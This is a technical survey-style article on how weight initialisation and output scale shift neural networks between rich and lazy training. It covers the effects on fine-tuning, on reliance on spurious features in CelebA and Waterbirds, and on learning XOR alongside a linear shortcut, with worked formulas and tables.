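Weight scale also remains a possible cause, since it helps set the complexity a network is biased towards. On Teney and colleagues' account, larger initial weights change both a tanh network's starting function and its solution.

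Recent work on sine networks shows that even a small change in initialisation scale can make a difference. The standard design draws the weights between hidden layers of N units from the range ±√6/√N. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik, 2025) reduces this range to ±√3/√N and sets the biases to zero. For 256 units, the limit falls from 0.153 to 0.108.

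They trained networks with ten hidden layers on a 128 × 128 image and then displayed the learned functions at 512 × 512. The standard networks filled the new pixels with high-frequency noise, which smaller initial weights largely prevented. Cutting the range of initial weights by less than a third has such a large effect because the networks are deep. In a very wide network, the standard range stretches small differences between inputs by about 10% per layer, or about 2.5 times over ten layers, while the smaller range leaves them almost unchanged.

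This experiment changed the weights and the starting function together. Training a tanh network that has large weights but initially outputs zero, because it is built from two copies whose outputs cancel, could separate their effects. If the network still reached a complex solution outside the lazy regime, the large weights would be the cause. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test only on ReLU networks, where weight size has much less effect on the shape of the function.

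### What fine-tuning keeps from pretraining

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input by its own coefficient and adds the results. Each coefficient is a difference of two products, v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻, where the w's are first-layer weights and the v's are second-layer weights. In this model, pretraining can act only through the sizes of the weights. A feature here is a single input, and a simple solution uses few inputs.

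If w and v are the initial weights for one input, the theory describes them by two numbers:

- the absolute scale, c = w² + v²
- the relative scale, λ = (w² − v²)/c, which runs from −1 (all the weight in the second layer) to 1 (all of it in the first)

After pretraining, the researchers reset the second-layer weights to a chosen size γ and adjust the first layer so that the network's output is zero. Fine-tuning therefore begins from the same function, whatever the network learned before.

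They prove that fine-tuning finds the coefficients that fit the new data at the lowest total cost. A coefficient z costs

q(z) = (τ/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/τ²) + (2z/τ) · arcsinh(2z/τ)]

If b is the coefficient that the same input had after pretraining, and γ = 0, then

τ = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + b²/c²))

When z is much smaller than τ, the penalty is about z²/(2τ). A large b makes τ large, so reusing the feature adds only a small penalty. When z is much larger than τ, the penalty grows almost in proportion to z, which favours solutions with few features. The table compares the penalty at z = 1 for a feature with b = 3.16 and for one that pretraining didn't use (b = 0).

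| Absolute scale c | Relative scale λ | Cost of a pretrained feature | Cost of a new feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.078 | 2.95 | 38 |
| 0.001 | −0.99 | 1.59 | 5.26 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 1.0 |

With small, balanced weights, fine-tuning strongly favours features from pretraining. Moving the initial weight into the second layer weakens this preference, and either a large absolute scale or a large γ removes it. These results describe the solutions reached after unlimited training, so in this model the influence of pretraining can be permanent even though the starting function is zero.

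The theory also shows that a network can't have the strongest preference for old features and the strongest preference for few features at once. The best setting depends on how the two tasks overlap:

| Features the new task needs | Best setting | Behaviour in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| none of the pretrained ones | λ near −1, small γ | rich, with little dependence on pretraining |
| all of the pretrained ones | small c, λ near 1 | lazy, with strong reuse |
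| a few of the pretrained ones | small c, intermediate λ | rich, with some reuse |

Anguita and colleagues tested these ideas on an 18-layer residual network, which they pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two others. Shrinking the initial weights of all but the last stage generally improved accuracy on the new classes, although the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. Enlarging all the initial weights reduced accuracy. In small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, smaller weights in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, generally helped too.

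The agreement with the theory is only qualitative. The researchers didn't control how many features the photograph tasks shared, and batch normalisation in the residual network cancels much of the direct effect of weight size. Smaller weights also make each training step larger relative to the weights, which could explain part of the gain.

The penalty formula is the same for core and spurious features. If pretraining relied on a spurious feature, a small absolute scale would make that feature easy to reuse too. The best scale for a pretrained bird classifier could therefore depend on whether pretraining taught it to recognise birds or backgrounds.

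## Faces and birds: scaling the output on CelebA and Waterbirds

The output scale α changes how a network learns without changing the function it starts from. In 2022, George and colleagues used α to compare rich and lazy training on photographs of faces and birds, where a person's gender or the background behind a bird could serve as a shortcut. Lazy networks relied less on the shortcut early in training, but the difference mostly disappeared by the end.

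### How the output scale works

The scaled output is, as before,

f_α(x) = f_θ₀(x) + α(f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x))

George and colleagues also divide the learning rate η by α². One step of gradient descent on a single example shows why. Let g be the slope of the error with respect to the output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is α·g·∇f_θ(x), so the step is

Δθ = −(η/α²) · α · g · ∇f_θ(x) = −(η/α) · g · ∇f_θ(x)

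and the scaled output changes by about

Δf_α(x) = α · ∇f_θ(x) · Δθ = −η · g · |∇f_θ(x)|²

The α cancels, so the output initially moves at its usual speed while the weights move only 1/α as far.

The linear approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the distance the weights have moved. If the weights move 1/α as far, those terms are 1/α² as large, and multiplying the output by α brings them up to 1/α of their original size. At α = 100, the approximation error is therefore about a hundredth of its usual size for the same progress. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over any fixed training time, the gap between the scaled network and its linear approximation is at most of order 1/α, provided the part multiplied by α starts at zero. Subtracting f_θ₀ ensures this.

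They also derived a way to predict laziness before training. For squared error, it uses the number

κ = (distance to the target) × (curvature) / (sensitivity)²

where the sensitivity is the size of the gradient ∇f_θ₀ and the curvature is the size of the second derivatives. If κ is far below 1, the error can fall a long way before the sensitivities change much. In the earlier example with output a·b, which had to rise by 3, κ is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 at a = b = 1. It falls to 0.015 with either a = b = 10 or α = 100.

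Without the learning-rate correction, a large α would make the steps too big and a small α would make training too slow, as *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) points out. The 1/α² correction suits SGD, which George and colleagues used. Adam cancels the size of the gradients, so its correction would be 1/α. *Unintended Effects on Adaptive Learning Rate for Training Neural Network* (2021) warns that combining output scaling with optimisers like Adam has led researchers to misinterpret experiments.

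The correction also suits large α better than small α. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, found that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/α² deep in the lazy regime. Deep in the rich regime, it is proportional to 1/α^(2/L) for a network with L layers, a much weaker dependence. George and colleagues tested no α below 0.5, where their correction multiplies the learning rate by four.

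### Other ways to move between the regimes

Chizat and colleagues introduced the idea that scale moves training between the two regimes. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) then worked out the whole transition for a simple model and showed that the scale can also determine which solution training reaches.

Lazy training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with α = 10 million, which made them almost exactly linear in their weights. One of them, VGG-11, reached 61.7% test accuracy, compared with 89.7% when trained normally. The lazy version's training accuracy was only 61.0%, so it had trouble fitting even the training data.

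The relative size of the layers matters too. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, in *Get rich quick* (2024), studied networks with one hidden layer, where each unit has input weights w and an output weight a. The gradient for w is proportional to a, so a large output weight makes the input weights learn faster. With equal learning rates, the difference

δ = a² − |w|²

stays constant throughout training, so the initial imbalance never goes away. They trained ReLU networks to imitate a smaller network. With a small overall scale and a positive δ, the hidden units lined up with those of the smaller network. With an equally small overall scale and a negative δ, they didn't. Small initial weights therefore don't guarantee rich training.

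α = 1 doesn't correspond to a fixed degree of richness, because the default initialisation also sets the balance between layers. This doesn't undermine the comparison on faces and birds, because runs with different α started from the same weights and so had the same balance.

### The two benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as hair colour and gender. The task is to decide whether a person is blond. In the data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender is a spurious feature. Gender alone can't solve the task, because most of the women aren't blond either, and a classifier that used only gender would do best to guess "not blond" for everyone. But the odds of being blond are about 15 times higher for women than for men, so gender could change a classifier's answer when the hair colour is hard to see.

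Waterbirds contains images of birds against water or land, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. Background and bird type usually match in the training images. According to *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), the smallest group is water birds on land in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA. In the Waterbirds test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. As *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains, this gives a more accurate estimate for the rare combinations.

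George and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network, ResNet18, on each dataset.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | hair colour | bird |
| Spurious feature | gender | background |
| Training images | 20,000 | 4,795 |
| Starting weights | random | pretrained on ImageNet, with a new last layer |
| Batch normalisation | none | yes, with fixed mean and variance |
| Learning rate at α = 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
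| Output scales | 0.5, 1 and 100 | 0.5, 1 and 100 |
| Balanced evaluation set | 180 images in each of four groups | 180 images in each of four groups |

The researchers avoided ordinary batch normalisation because its mean and variance shift slightly with every batch, and a large α would magnify those shifts. For the bird network, which was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they kept the mean and variance at their pretrained values.

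As with the coloured digits, the images that break the spurious correlation reveal how far a network relies on it.

### Early differences that fade

George and colleagues compared the networks at equal accuracy on the images that follow the spurious correlation, because lazy networks learn more slowly and comparing them after the same number of steps would be misleading. Early in training, the network with α = 100 was more accurate both on the images that don't follow the correlation and on the balanced test images overall. Later the three runs converged, and on Waterbirds the networks with α = 0.5 and α = 1 finished slightly ahead. The researchers repeated the experiments with other random seeds, but they present the results as curves without giving accuracies.

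The Waterbirds groups are easier to interpret than the CelebA groups, because the paper defines them by whether bird and background match. For CelebA, the text describes the subgroups as men and women, while the plots label them as with and without the spurious correlation. These divisions differ because, among women, only those with blond hair fit the correlation.

Pretraining also makes the bird result harder to interpret. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) took a larger residual network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer, using the Waterbirds validation images. The network reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, although its internal features had never been trained on Waterbirds. A lazy network that starts from such features can already recognise birds fairly well. The CelebA network had no such advantage, so its early result is better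 evidence that lazy training itself reduces reliance on the shortcut.

George and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where they had no spurious feature but could rank images by difficulty. They counted an image as easy if networks usually classified it correctly even when it was left out of their training data. Both networks learned easy images first, but the rich network showed a stronger preference for them. At α = 100, the tangent kernel, the last layer's features and the on-off pattern of the ReLUs all stayed nearly constant, which confirms that this network was lazy. The lazy network needed 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the rich one.

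The preference for easy examples can be useful. When the researchers gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, the rich network learned the correctly labelled images first and nearly ignored the rest. The lazy network learned more of the wrong labels along with the right ones, and its best test error was higher. In both settings, rich training favours the pattern that most examples share. This helps when the exceptions are mistakes, but hurts when they are the images that separate the core feature from the shortcut.

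The smaller learning rate used at α = 100 doesn't explain the label-noise result. At α = 1, learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.000001, the rate used at α = 100, gave much the same path when compared at equal progress. The researchers didn't report this check for faces and birds, where it matters because *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* found that learning rates can affect reliance on spurious features.

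### A model with two modes

A small model shows how the regime can change the order of learning. It treats the spurious and core features as two separate directions in the input, called modes. For each mode, μ measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction, θ is the coefficient the model gives it, and θ* is the coefficient that fits the labels. The error from one mode is

½ · μ · (θ − θ*)²

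The model stores each coefficient as θ = w²/2 and trains the weight w. Since θ changes by w for each unit of change in w, gradient descent with very small steps gives

dw/dt = μ(θ* − θ) · w

dθ/dt = w · dw/dt = μw²(θ* − θ) = 2μθ(θ* − θ)

This is logistic growth. A small θ grows slowly at first, then speeds up and levels off near θ*. Its early growth rate is about 2μθ*, which depends on the labels through θ*.

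In the lazy regime, the sensitivity of θ to w stays at its initial value w₀. Replacing w by w₀ in both steps, and using w₀² = 2θ₀, gives

dθ/dt = μw₀²(θ* − θ) = 2μθ₀(θ* − θ)

The rate is now 2μθ₀, which doesn't depend on the labels. The published formula gives μθ₀, which is missing a factor of two. The missing factor affects how long lazy training takes, but not the order in which the network learns the modes.

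Solving the two equations gives

rich: θ(t) = θ* / (1 + (θ*/θ₀ − 1) · e^(−2μθ*t))

lazy: θ(t) = θ* − (θ* − θ₀) · e^(−2μθ₀t)

Suppose both modes start at θ₀ = 0.001. The spurious mode has μ = 1 and θ* = 1, and the core mode has μ = 0.5 and θ* = 0.5. In the rich regime, the spurious mode gets halfway to its target at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. The core mode is then at

0.5 / (1 + 499 · e^(−0.5 × 3.45)) ≈ 0.0056

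or about 1% of its target. In the lazy regime, the spurious mode takes until t ≈ 346 to get halfway, and by then the core mode has reached 0.147, or 29% of its target. The gap widens as training continues.

| Progress of the spurious mode | Core mode, rich | Core mode, lazy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 29% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 68% |
| 99% | 3.4% | 90% |

The spurious mode has twice the μ and twice the θ*, so its rate is four times higher in the rich regime but only twice as high in the lazy regime. Logistic growth turns this advantage into a long head start, but larger starting weights shrink it. With weights ten times larger, θ₀ is 0.1, and when the spurious mode is halfway, the core mode is at 30% in the rich regime and 40% in the lazy one. Part of this is because the core mode now starts at 20%.

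Lazy training doesn't always favour the core feature. Suppose the spurious mode has μ = 1 but θ* = 0.2, and the core mode has μ = 0.5 and θ* = 1. The spurious feature now varies more across the inputs but is less closely tied to the labels. Rich training learns the core mode faster, at a rate of 1 compared with 0.4 for the spurious mode, while lazy training learns the spurious mode twice as fast. Shortcuts can dominate in both regimes, as *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shows using the tangent kernel and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a network that can learn new features.

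### When the order of learning matters

In this model, both regimes reach the same solution, because each mode has a single best coefficient that training eventually reaches, whatever order the modes are learned in. This agrees with the convergence of the runs on faces and birds, though real networks have many more ways to fit their data.

Early stopping can make the order matter. In the first example, when the rich model has removed about 90% of its initial training error, its spurious mode is at 99% and its core mode is at only 3%. When the lazy model reaches the same training error, its spurious mode is at 72% and its core mode is at 47%. If training stopped at this error, the rich model would rely almost entirely on the shortcut, while the lazy model would use both features.

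The choice of validation images therefore matters. If they contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, average accuracy can be high before the network has learned much of the core feature. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem, and using it instead might favour longer training in the rich regime.

The regime can also affect which solution training reaches when several fit the training data. Woodworth and colleagues' model is a version of the diagonal linear network from the theory of fine-tuning, with all weights starting at the same size. Training approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients as the initial weights shrink to zero, and the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients as they grow.

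For example, suppose the label is y, the spurious input is always y and the core input is always y/2. Any coefficients with

β_spurious + β_core/2 = 1

fit the data perfectly. Very small initial weights give coefficients of 1 and 0, so the model ignores the core feature. Very large ones give 0.8 and 0.4, so it uses both. If the spurious input then changes sign, the two models output −y and −0.6y. The lazy model relies less on the shortcut, but it still gives the wrong answer. Permanent differences of this kind can also fall short of the full contrast in practice, because Woodworth and colleagues show that the small-weight solution may require exponentially small weights.

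A single counterexample removes this freedom. If the training data includes one case where the spurious input is −y and the core input is still y/2, the coefficients must also satisfy

−β_spurious + β_core/2 = 1

The only solution is then a coefficient of 0 for the spurious feature and 2 for the core feature, whatever the initial scale. CelebA and Waterbirds also contain counterexamples, such as blond men and water birds on land. But a large network can memorise a few exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everything else, so counterexamples constrain it less than they constrain the two-coefficient model.

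A network can also learn the core feature and still base its answers partly on the shortcut. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that standard networks trained on Waterbirds relied heavily on the background, but the same networks reached nearly 94% accuracy on their worst group when the backgrounds were removed from the test images. A network that learns the background first can therefore still learn the bird, and the final weight on each feature matters as well as the order in which the network learns them.

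### Later tests of scale

No one seems to have directly replicated the face and bird experiments. The closest later test is in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, where Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) trained a ResNet18 on the ten-class collages of digits and photographs. They multiplied the network's initial parameters by 1/32 and compared it with a network initialised at the standard scale.

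The researchers tested what the network's last layer still represented, rather than the network's answers. At intervals during training, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to that layer's features, using collages in which the two tiles were unrelated. The classifier correctly identified about 99% of the digits but at most about 45% of the photographs, compared with about 90% of the photographs for a network trained on photographs alone.

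Longer training made the features less useful for photographs. Between passes 64 and 256 through the data, the classifier's accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points with small initial parameters and by 6.4 points at the standard scale. This difference of 1.7 points is weak evidence for an effect of scale, because it is smaller than the uncertainty of ±2.4 points that Tsoy and Konstantinov give for the standard scale. They take it as a sign that training closer to the lazy regime helps when conditions change.

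Two other results are consistent with counterexamples and feature weights playing a role. The late drop disappeared when 5% of the training digits could disagree with the photograph. It also disappeared when the researchers removed the linear classifier's penalty on large weights, although the classifier's weights then grew much larger. The network had apparently kept some information about the photographs, but in a weaker form.

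On images without a deliberate shortcut, test accuracy can be highest at an output scale below the default, where training is richer. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, multiplied the outputs of several image classifiers by different constants and trained each one to more than 99% accuracy on its training images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network reached 59.8% test accuracy with a multiplier of 1/16, up from 53.6% at the default of 1. Even smaller multipliers lowered accuracy again. Richer training helped here, whereas on CelebA and Waterbirds lazier training reduced early reliance on the shortcut. Tuning the output scale for ordinary test accuracy could therefore make a network more dependent on a shortcut, especially if training stops early, but the experiment included no spurious feature that could test this.

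## A linear shortcut beside a non-linear target: what has been proved

In the face and bird experiments, lazy networks relied less on the shortcut early in training, but nobody can say exactly how complex a background or a bird is. Theorists have therefore studied artificial data in which the spurious feature follows a linear rule and the core feature doesn't. They have proved that networks with small initial weights can follow the linear rule and ignore everything else. The theory for lazy networks is more limited, but it suggests that they use more of the other inputs and have more trouble learning some non-linear targets.

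### The XOR target

The standard non-linear target is XOR (exclusive or). It has two inputs, each either 1 or −1, and the label is y = −x₁x₂, which is 1 when the inputs differ.

| x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

A linear rule computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs the sign of the result. It gets the two middle rows right only if both results are positive. Those results add up to 2b, so b must be positive. It gets the top and bottom rows right only if both results are negative. Those also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. Since b can't be both, no linear rule can get all four rows right. Neither input alone helps predict the label, because each label occurs equally often with either value of that input.

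Four ReLU units are enough to compute XOR exactly:

f(x) = ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

Each absolute value takes two units, since |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u).

A third input, x₃, can serve as the shortcut. It equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the rest, the exceptions, which make up a fraction λ of the data. If λ is 0.05, the linear rule "answer x₃" is right 95% of the time, while XOR is always right.

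### Why the largest margin can ignore non-linear inputs

Morwani and colleagues proved a result about a different kind of non-linear feature. In their data, one input is at least γ for one class and at most −γ for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. No other input separates them with a single threshold, but at least one does so with a non-linear boundary. For example, that input might be 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other. The inputs must be independent within each class. This rules out XOR, where the label and x₁ together determine x₂.

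The theorem covers infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained in the rich regime with γ of at least 1. If training converges, and some technical conditions hold, the network ends up with only two distinct kinds of unit and computes a multiple of

max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁)

where x₁ is now the linearly separable input. The output doesn't depend on any other input, however many useful non-linear ones there are.

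The reason is the margin, which is the smallest value, over all the examples, of the network's output multiplied by the correct label. Chizat and Bach had shown that rich training of such networks, when it converges, reaches the largest margin possible for a given total weight size. With γ = 1, the two-unit solution has a margin of about 0.35. A network that used only one of the 0-or-±1 inputs could have one unit for 1, one for −1 and a third that makes the output negative at 0. The third unit also cancels half of the positive output at 1 and −1, so the margin is only 0.1 for the same total weight size.

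The condition on γ makes the linear input strong as well as simple. The linear input separates the classes by a gap of at least 2, while the assumptions allow a gap of at most 1 along any other input. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where the simple feature is weak and the complex one is strong. It also assumes that the linear input predicts the class without exception, so relying on it causes no errors on the training data.

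Morwani and colleagues proved a narrower result for lazy training. It applies to one dataset with many inputs, where the linear input is γ or −γ and all the others follow the 0-or-±1 pattern. The value of γ must be at least 7 and smaller than a small multiple of the square root of the number of inputs. If the linear input is taken from one example and the rest from another, the network predicts the label of the example that supplied the linear input.

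The proof shows that the lazy network does use the other inputs. Suppose γ = 7 and the linear input of a positive example is lowered from 7 while the other inputs stay fixed. The rich solution changes its classification at 0. The lazy network still classifies the example as positive at −4.9 and changes only between about −5 and −6.6. The linear input decides the classification in the theorem because a full swap takes it to −7, past this range.

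### Swapping directions between real images

Morwani and colleagues then tested whether networks trained on real photographs also depend on a few directions. They used a residual network pretrained on ImageNet to convert each image into 2,048 numbers, then trained a network with 100 hidden units on those numbers. Their datasets included Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

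For rich networks, the researchers took the few directions along which the first layer's weights were largest. The weights of lazy networks stayed spread over many directions, so the researchers had to search for a small set that determined the network's answer. They then combined one image's components along the chosen directions with the rest of another image. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a second network, trained without the chosen directions.

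| Dataset and regime | Directions kept | Normal accuracy | Answer matches the image that supplied the kept directions | Answer matches the other image | Second network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, rich | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Imagenette, lazy | 15 | 80.0% | 68.3% | 11.9% | 77.3% |
| Waterbirds, rich | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds, lazy | 6 | 90.5% | 89.7% | 62.4% | 89.5% |

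In both regimes, a few of the 2,048 directions almost completely determine the answer, even though the rest contain enough information to classify most images. The 62% for Waterbirds is probably close to chance, because most of the training images show land birds and the researchers weighted accuracy to match the training set.

On Imagenette and Waterbirds, the lazy networks depended somewhat more on the remaining directions than the rich ones did. Swapping those directions changed the lazy networks' outputs by 56% on Imagenette and 37% on Waterbirds, compared with 34% and 25% for the rich networks. On the collages of digits and photographs, the swap changed the rich network's outputs more, by 39% compared with 25% for the lazy one. These comparisons are rough because the researchers chose the directions differently in the two regimes.

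The experiment also doesn't show whether the three Waterbirds directions represent the background or the bird. A network could depend on very few directions and still use the core feature. Weighting accuracy to match the training set makes it harder to tell which feature the network uses, since background and bird usually match there.

### How the shortcut holds back XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar studied XOR with a linear shortcut in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Two of each example's d inputs determine the label, one is the shortcut x₃, and the rest are random. They built on *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, in which Glasgow (2023) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with small initial weights can learn XOR when there is no shortcut. The number of examples it needs is proportional to d, apart from factors that grow like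 powers of log d.

The initialisation scale θ is the norm of each unit's input weight vector and the magnitude of its output weight. At first the network's outputs are close to zero. The shortcut input correlates with the label by itself, so the gradient moves every unit towards it from the first step. The XOR inputs don't individually correlate with the label, so a unit can learn XOR only through the non-linearity of its ReLU, and the strength of that gradient depends on how closely the unit's random initial weights already align with a useful direction.

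If w_sp is a unit's weight on the shortcut, w_sig is the size of its weight in the XOR direction and η is the learning rate, one step changes them by roughly

shortcut: η(|w_sp| + θ)

XOR: at most about η(w_sig + θ/√d)

up to constants and powers of log d. Both weights can grow exponentially, but the fixed part of the push is about √d times smaller for XOR. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. After a short first phase, the network's answer equals x₃ for almost every input.

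In the longer second phase, the shortcut slows the learning of XOR. The error measure gives each example a weight of 1/(1 + e^m), where m is now that example's margin. Examples that fit the shortcut have a positive margin and soon get little weight. The exceptions have a negative margin and get a large weight, but there are few of them. All examples push the network towards XOR, and the exceptions also push it away from the shortcut. The table shows the size of each push in a simplified version of the model, where the margin is m for ordinary examples and −m for exceptions.

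| Share of exceptions | m | Push towards XOR | Push towards the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

When 0.1% of the examples are exceptions, the push towards XOR falls by a factor of ten before the network has learned it. A second obstacle is that once a unit has a large weight on x₃, that input alone switches it on or off. While the unit is on, it responds linearly to x₁ and x₂, so it can't help compute XOR.

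LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, at about the time the network would have learned XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as d grows. The result requires small initial weights, a share of exceptions that shrinks faster than 1/log d, and well over d·log⁶(d)/θ² new examples in each batch.

More data doesn't necessarily help the network learn XOR. If θ shrinks like a power of 1/d, the required batches are so large that the network sees far more examples than it would need for XOR alone, yet it still follows the shortcut. The researchers suggest that very small initial weights slow the learning of XOR even further.

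The theorem applies only up to a particular training time, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later. Every batch is new, so the network can't memorise the exceptions, and they keep producing errors that further training could reduce.

### When exceptions are more common

With a fixed share of exceptions, the network may eventually learn XOR, though LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this preliminary. They simulated networks of ten units on 100 inputs, with θ = 0.01. When exceptions were common enough, the weights on the shortcut grew and then shrank, and several units learned XOR around step 500. Networks of 50 units eventually classified the exceptions correctly too.

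But the network kept the shortcut. Its units split into two groups, one for XOR and one for the shortcut. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on Waterbirds can recognise birds well even though they rely on the background.

The researchers also analysed a simplified model with one unit. The shortcut grows until its margin reaches

m* = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

At that point the pushes from ordinary examples and exceptions cancel. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

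R = 2λ(1 − λ)m*

and overtakes the shortcut after about ln(√m*/w₀)/(ηR) steps, where w₀ is the XOR weight when the shortcut levels off. The table uses η = 0.05 and w₀ = 0.001.

| Share of exceptions | m* | R | Steps until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 370 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 11,400 |

A smaller initial scale matters much less than a smaller share of exceptions, because w₀ appears only inside a logarithm. Making w₀ a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the first figure, to about 720 steps. In this model, the initial scale affects when the network learns XOR but not whether it does. The model leaves out interactions between units, and the researchers haven't proved the same result for a full network.

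### What very small weights select

Tsoy and Konstantinov examined the limit in which all the initial weights of a two-layer network shrink towards zero. While the outputs are tiny, the units don't affect each other. Each one turns towards a direction v in which the average of

y · max(0, v · x)

is largest, or most negative if the unit's output weight is negative. Units that reach the strongest of these directions grow much faster than the rest and soon determine the answer. The number of such directions depends on the data, not on the number of units.

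Their XOR-like data forms four clusters, one around each end of two perpendicular axes, with one label per axis. The strongest directions are the four that point at the clusters. The probability that a network finds all four rises quickly with its width and, according to their formula, is about 99% for 20 units. In an experiment with 4,096 units, nearly all units lined up with these four directions, and the few that didn't had smaller weights.

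The researchers also showed that, for this dataset, the concentration becomes more extreme late in training, as the aligned weights keep growing and everything else becomes negligible. This result assumes that a four-unit version of the network converges to a balanced solution, which they checked by simulation.

Their data contains no shortcut, so the network concentrates on the target itself. They don't apply the theory to XOR with a shortcut, but it gives a prediction for LaBonte and Muthukumar's data. The average is (1 − 2λ)/2 in the direction of x₃ and √(2 + (1 − 4λ)²)/4 in the best direction that uses XOR. With 5% exceptions (λ = 0.05), these are 0.45 and 0.41, so the network should concentrate on the shortcut. With 20%, they are 0.30 and 0.36, so it should concentrate on XOR. The two averages are equal at λ = 1/8.

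Vanishingly small initial weights should therefore lead to an all-or-nothing outcome early in training, with the shortcut dominating when fewer than 12.5% of the examples are exceptions. If the initial weights are small but not vanishingly small, the units may grow large before they finish changing direction. The shortcut's early advantage could then put it ahead even when exceptions are more common.

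### Shortcuts in the tangent kernel

A shortcut can dominate even without small initial weights. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed the tangent kernel, which stays fixed in lazy training. The kernel splits any function into components called eigenfunctions, and in lazy training the network learns each one at a speed set by its eigenvalue. It therefore quickly learns a shortcut that corresponds to an eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue.

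They proved this for linear networks on data that forms round clusters. Suppose the cluster centres are perpendicular and all at distance 1 from the origin. If a cluster contains a share π of the data and the variance within clusters is σ², the component pointing at that cluster has

learning speed: σ² + π

final weight: π / (σ² + π)

Shortcut clusters are large because most examples follow the shortcut. The table compares a shortcut cluster containing 47.5% of the data with a cluster of exceptions containing 2.5%.

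| Variance σ² | Speed, shortcut and exceptions | Ratio | Final weight, shortcut and exceptions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.485 and 0.035 | 14 | 0.98 and 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.475 and 1.025 | 1.4 | 0.32 and 0.024 | 13 |

Learning speed thus doesn't always predict final influence. In tight clusters, the network learns the shortcut much sooner than the exceptions, but the exceptions end up with nearly as much influence. It learns both at similar speeds when the clusters are spread out, yet ends up relying far more on the shortcut.

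The formula for the final weight describes the best linear fit under squared error, so it applies to any linear network that reaches that fit, lazy or not. Lim and colleagues also showed that a strong penalty on large outputs, which prevents the network from maximising its margin, leads to the same balance of features. Large margins are therefore not the only cause of shortcut learning.

The theorems are about linear networks, which can't compute XOR, so they don't cover a choice between a linear shortcut and a non-linear target. The researchers also tested a non-linear network by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. Shortcut labels lined up better than the true labels with the kernel eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's own test predictions, which made some agreement likely.

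### Lazy networks and XOR

XOR is much harder for lazy networks than a linear rule. With 100 inputs, there are 100 single inputs to choose from but 4,950 pairs. The random initial weights don't favour any pair, and lazy training can't change the features to pick out the right one. Glasgow explains that methods based on a fixed kernel need at least on the order of d examples for a linear target and d² for XOR, where d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is the difference between thousands and millions of examples, ignoring constants. In the rich regime, the number of examples needed to learn XOR without a shortcut is close to proportional to d.

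If the training set is large enough for the linear rule but too small for XOR, a lazy network can learn the shortcut but has little chance of learning the target. Lazy training widens the gap between the two features in this problem. It could narrow the gap in the two-mode model of faces and birds, because that model gives the network a ready-made direction for the core feature.

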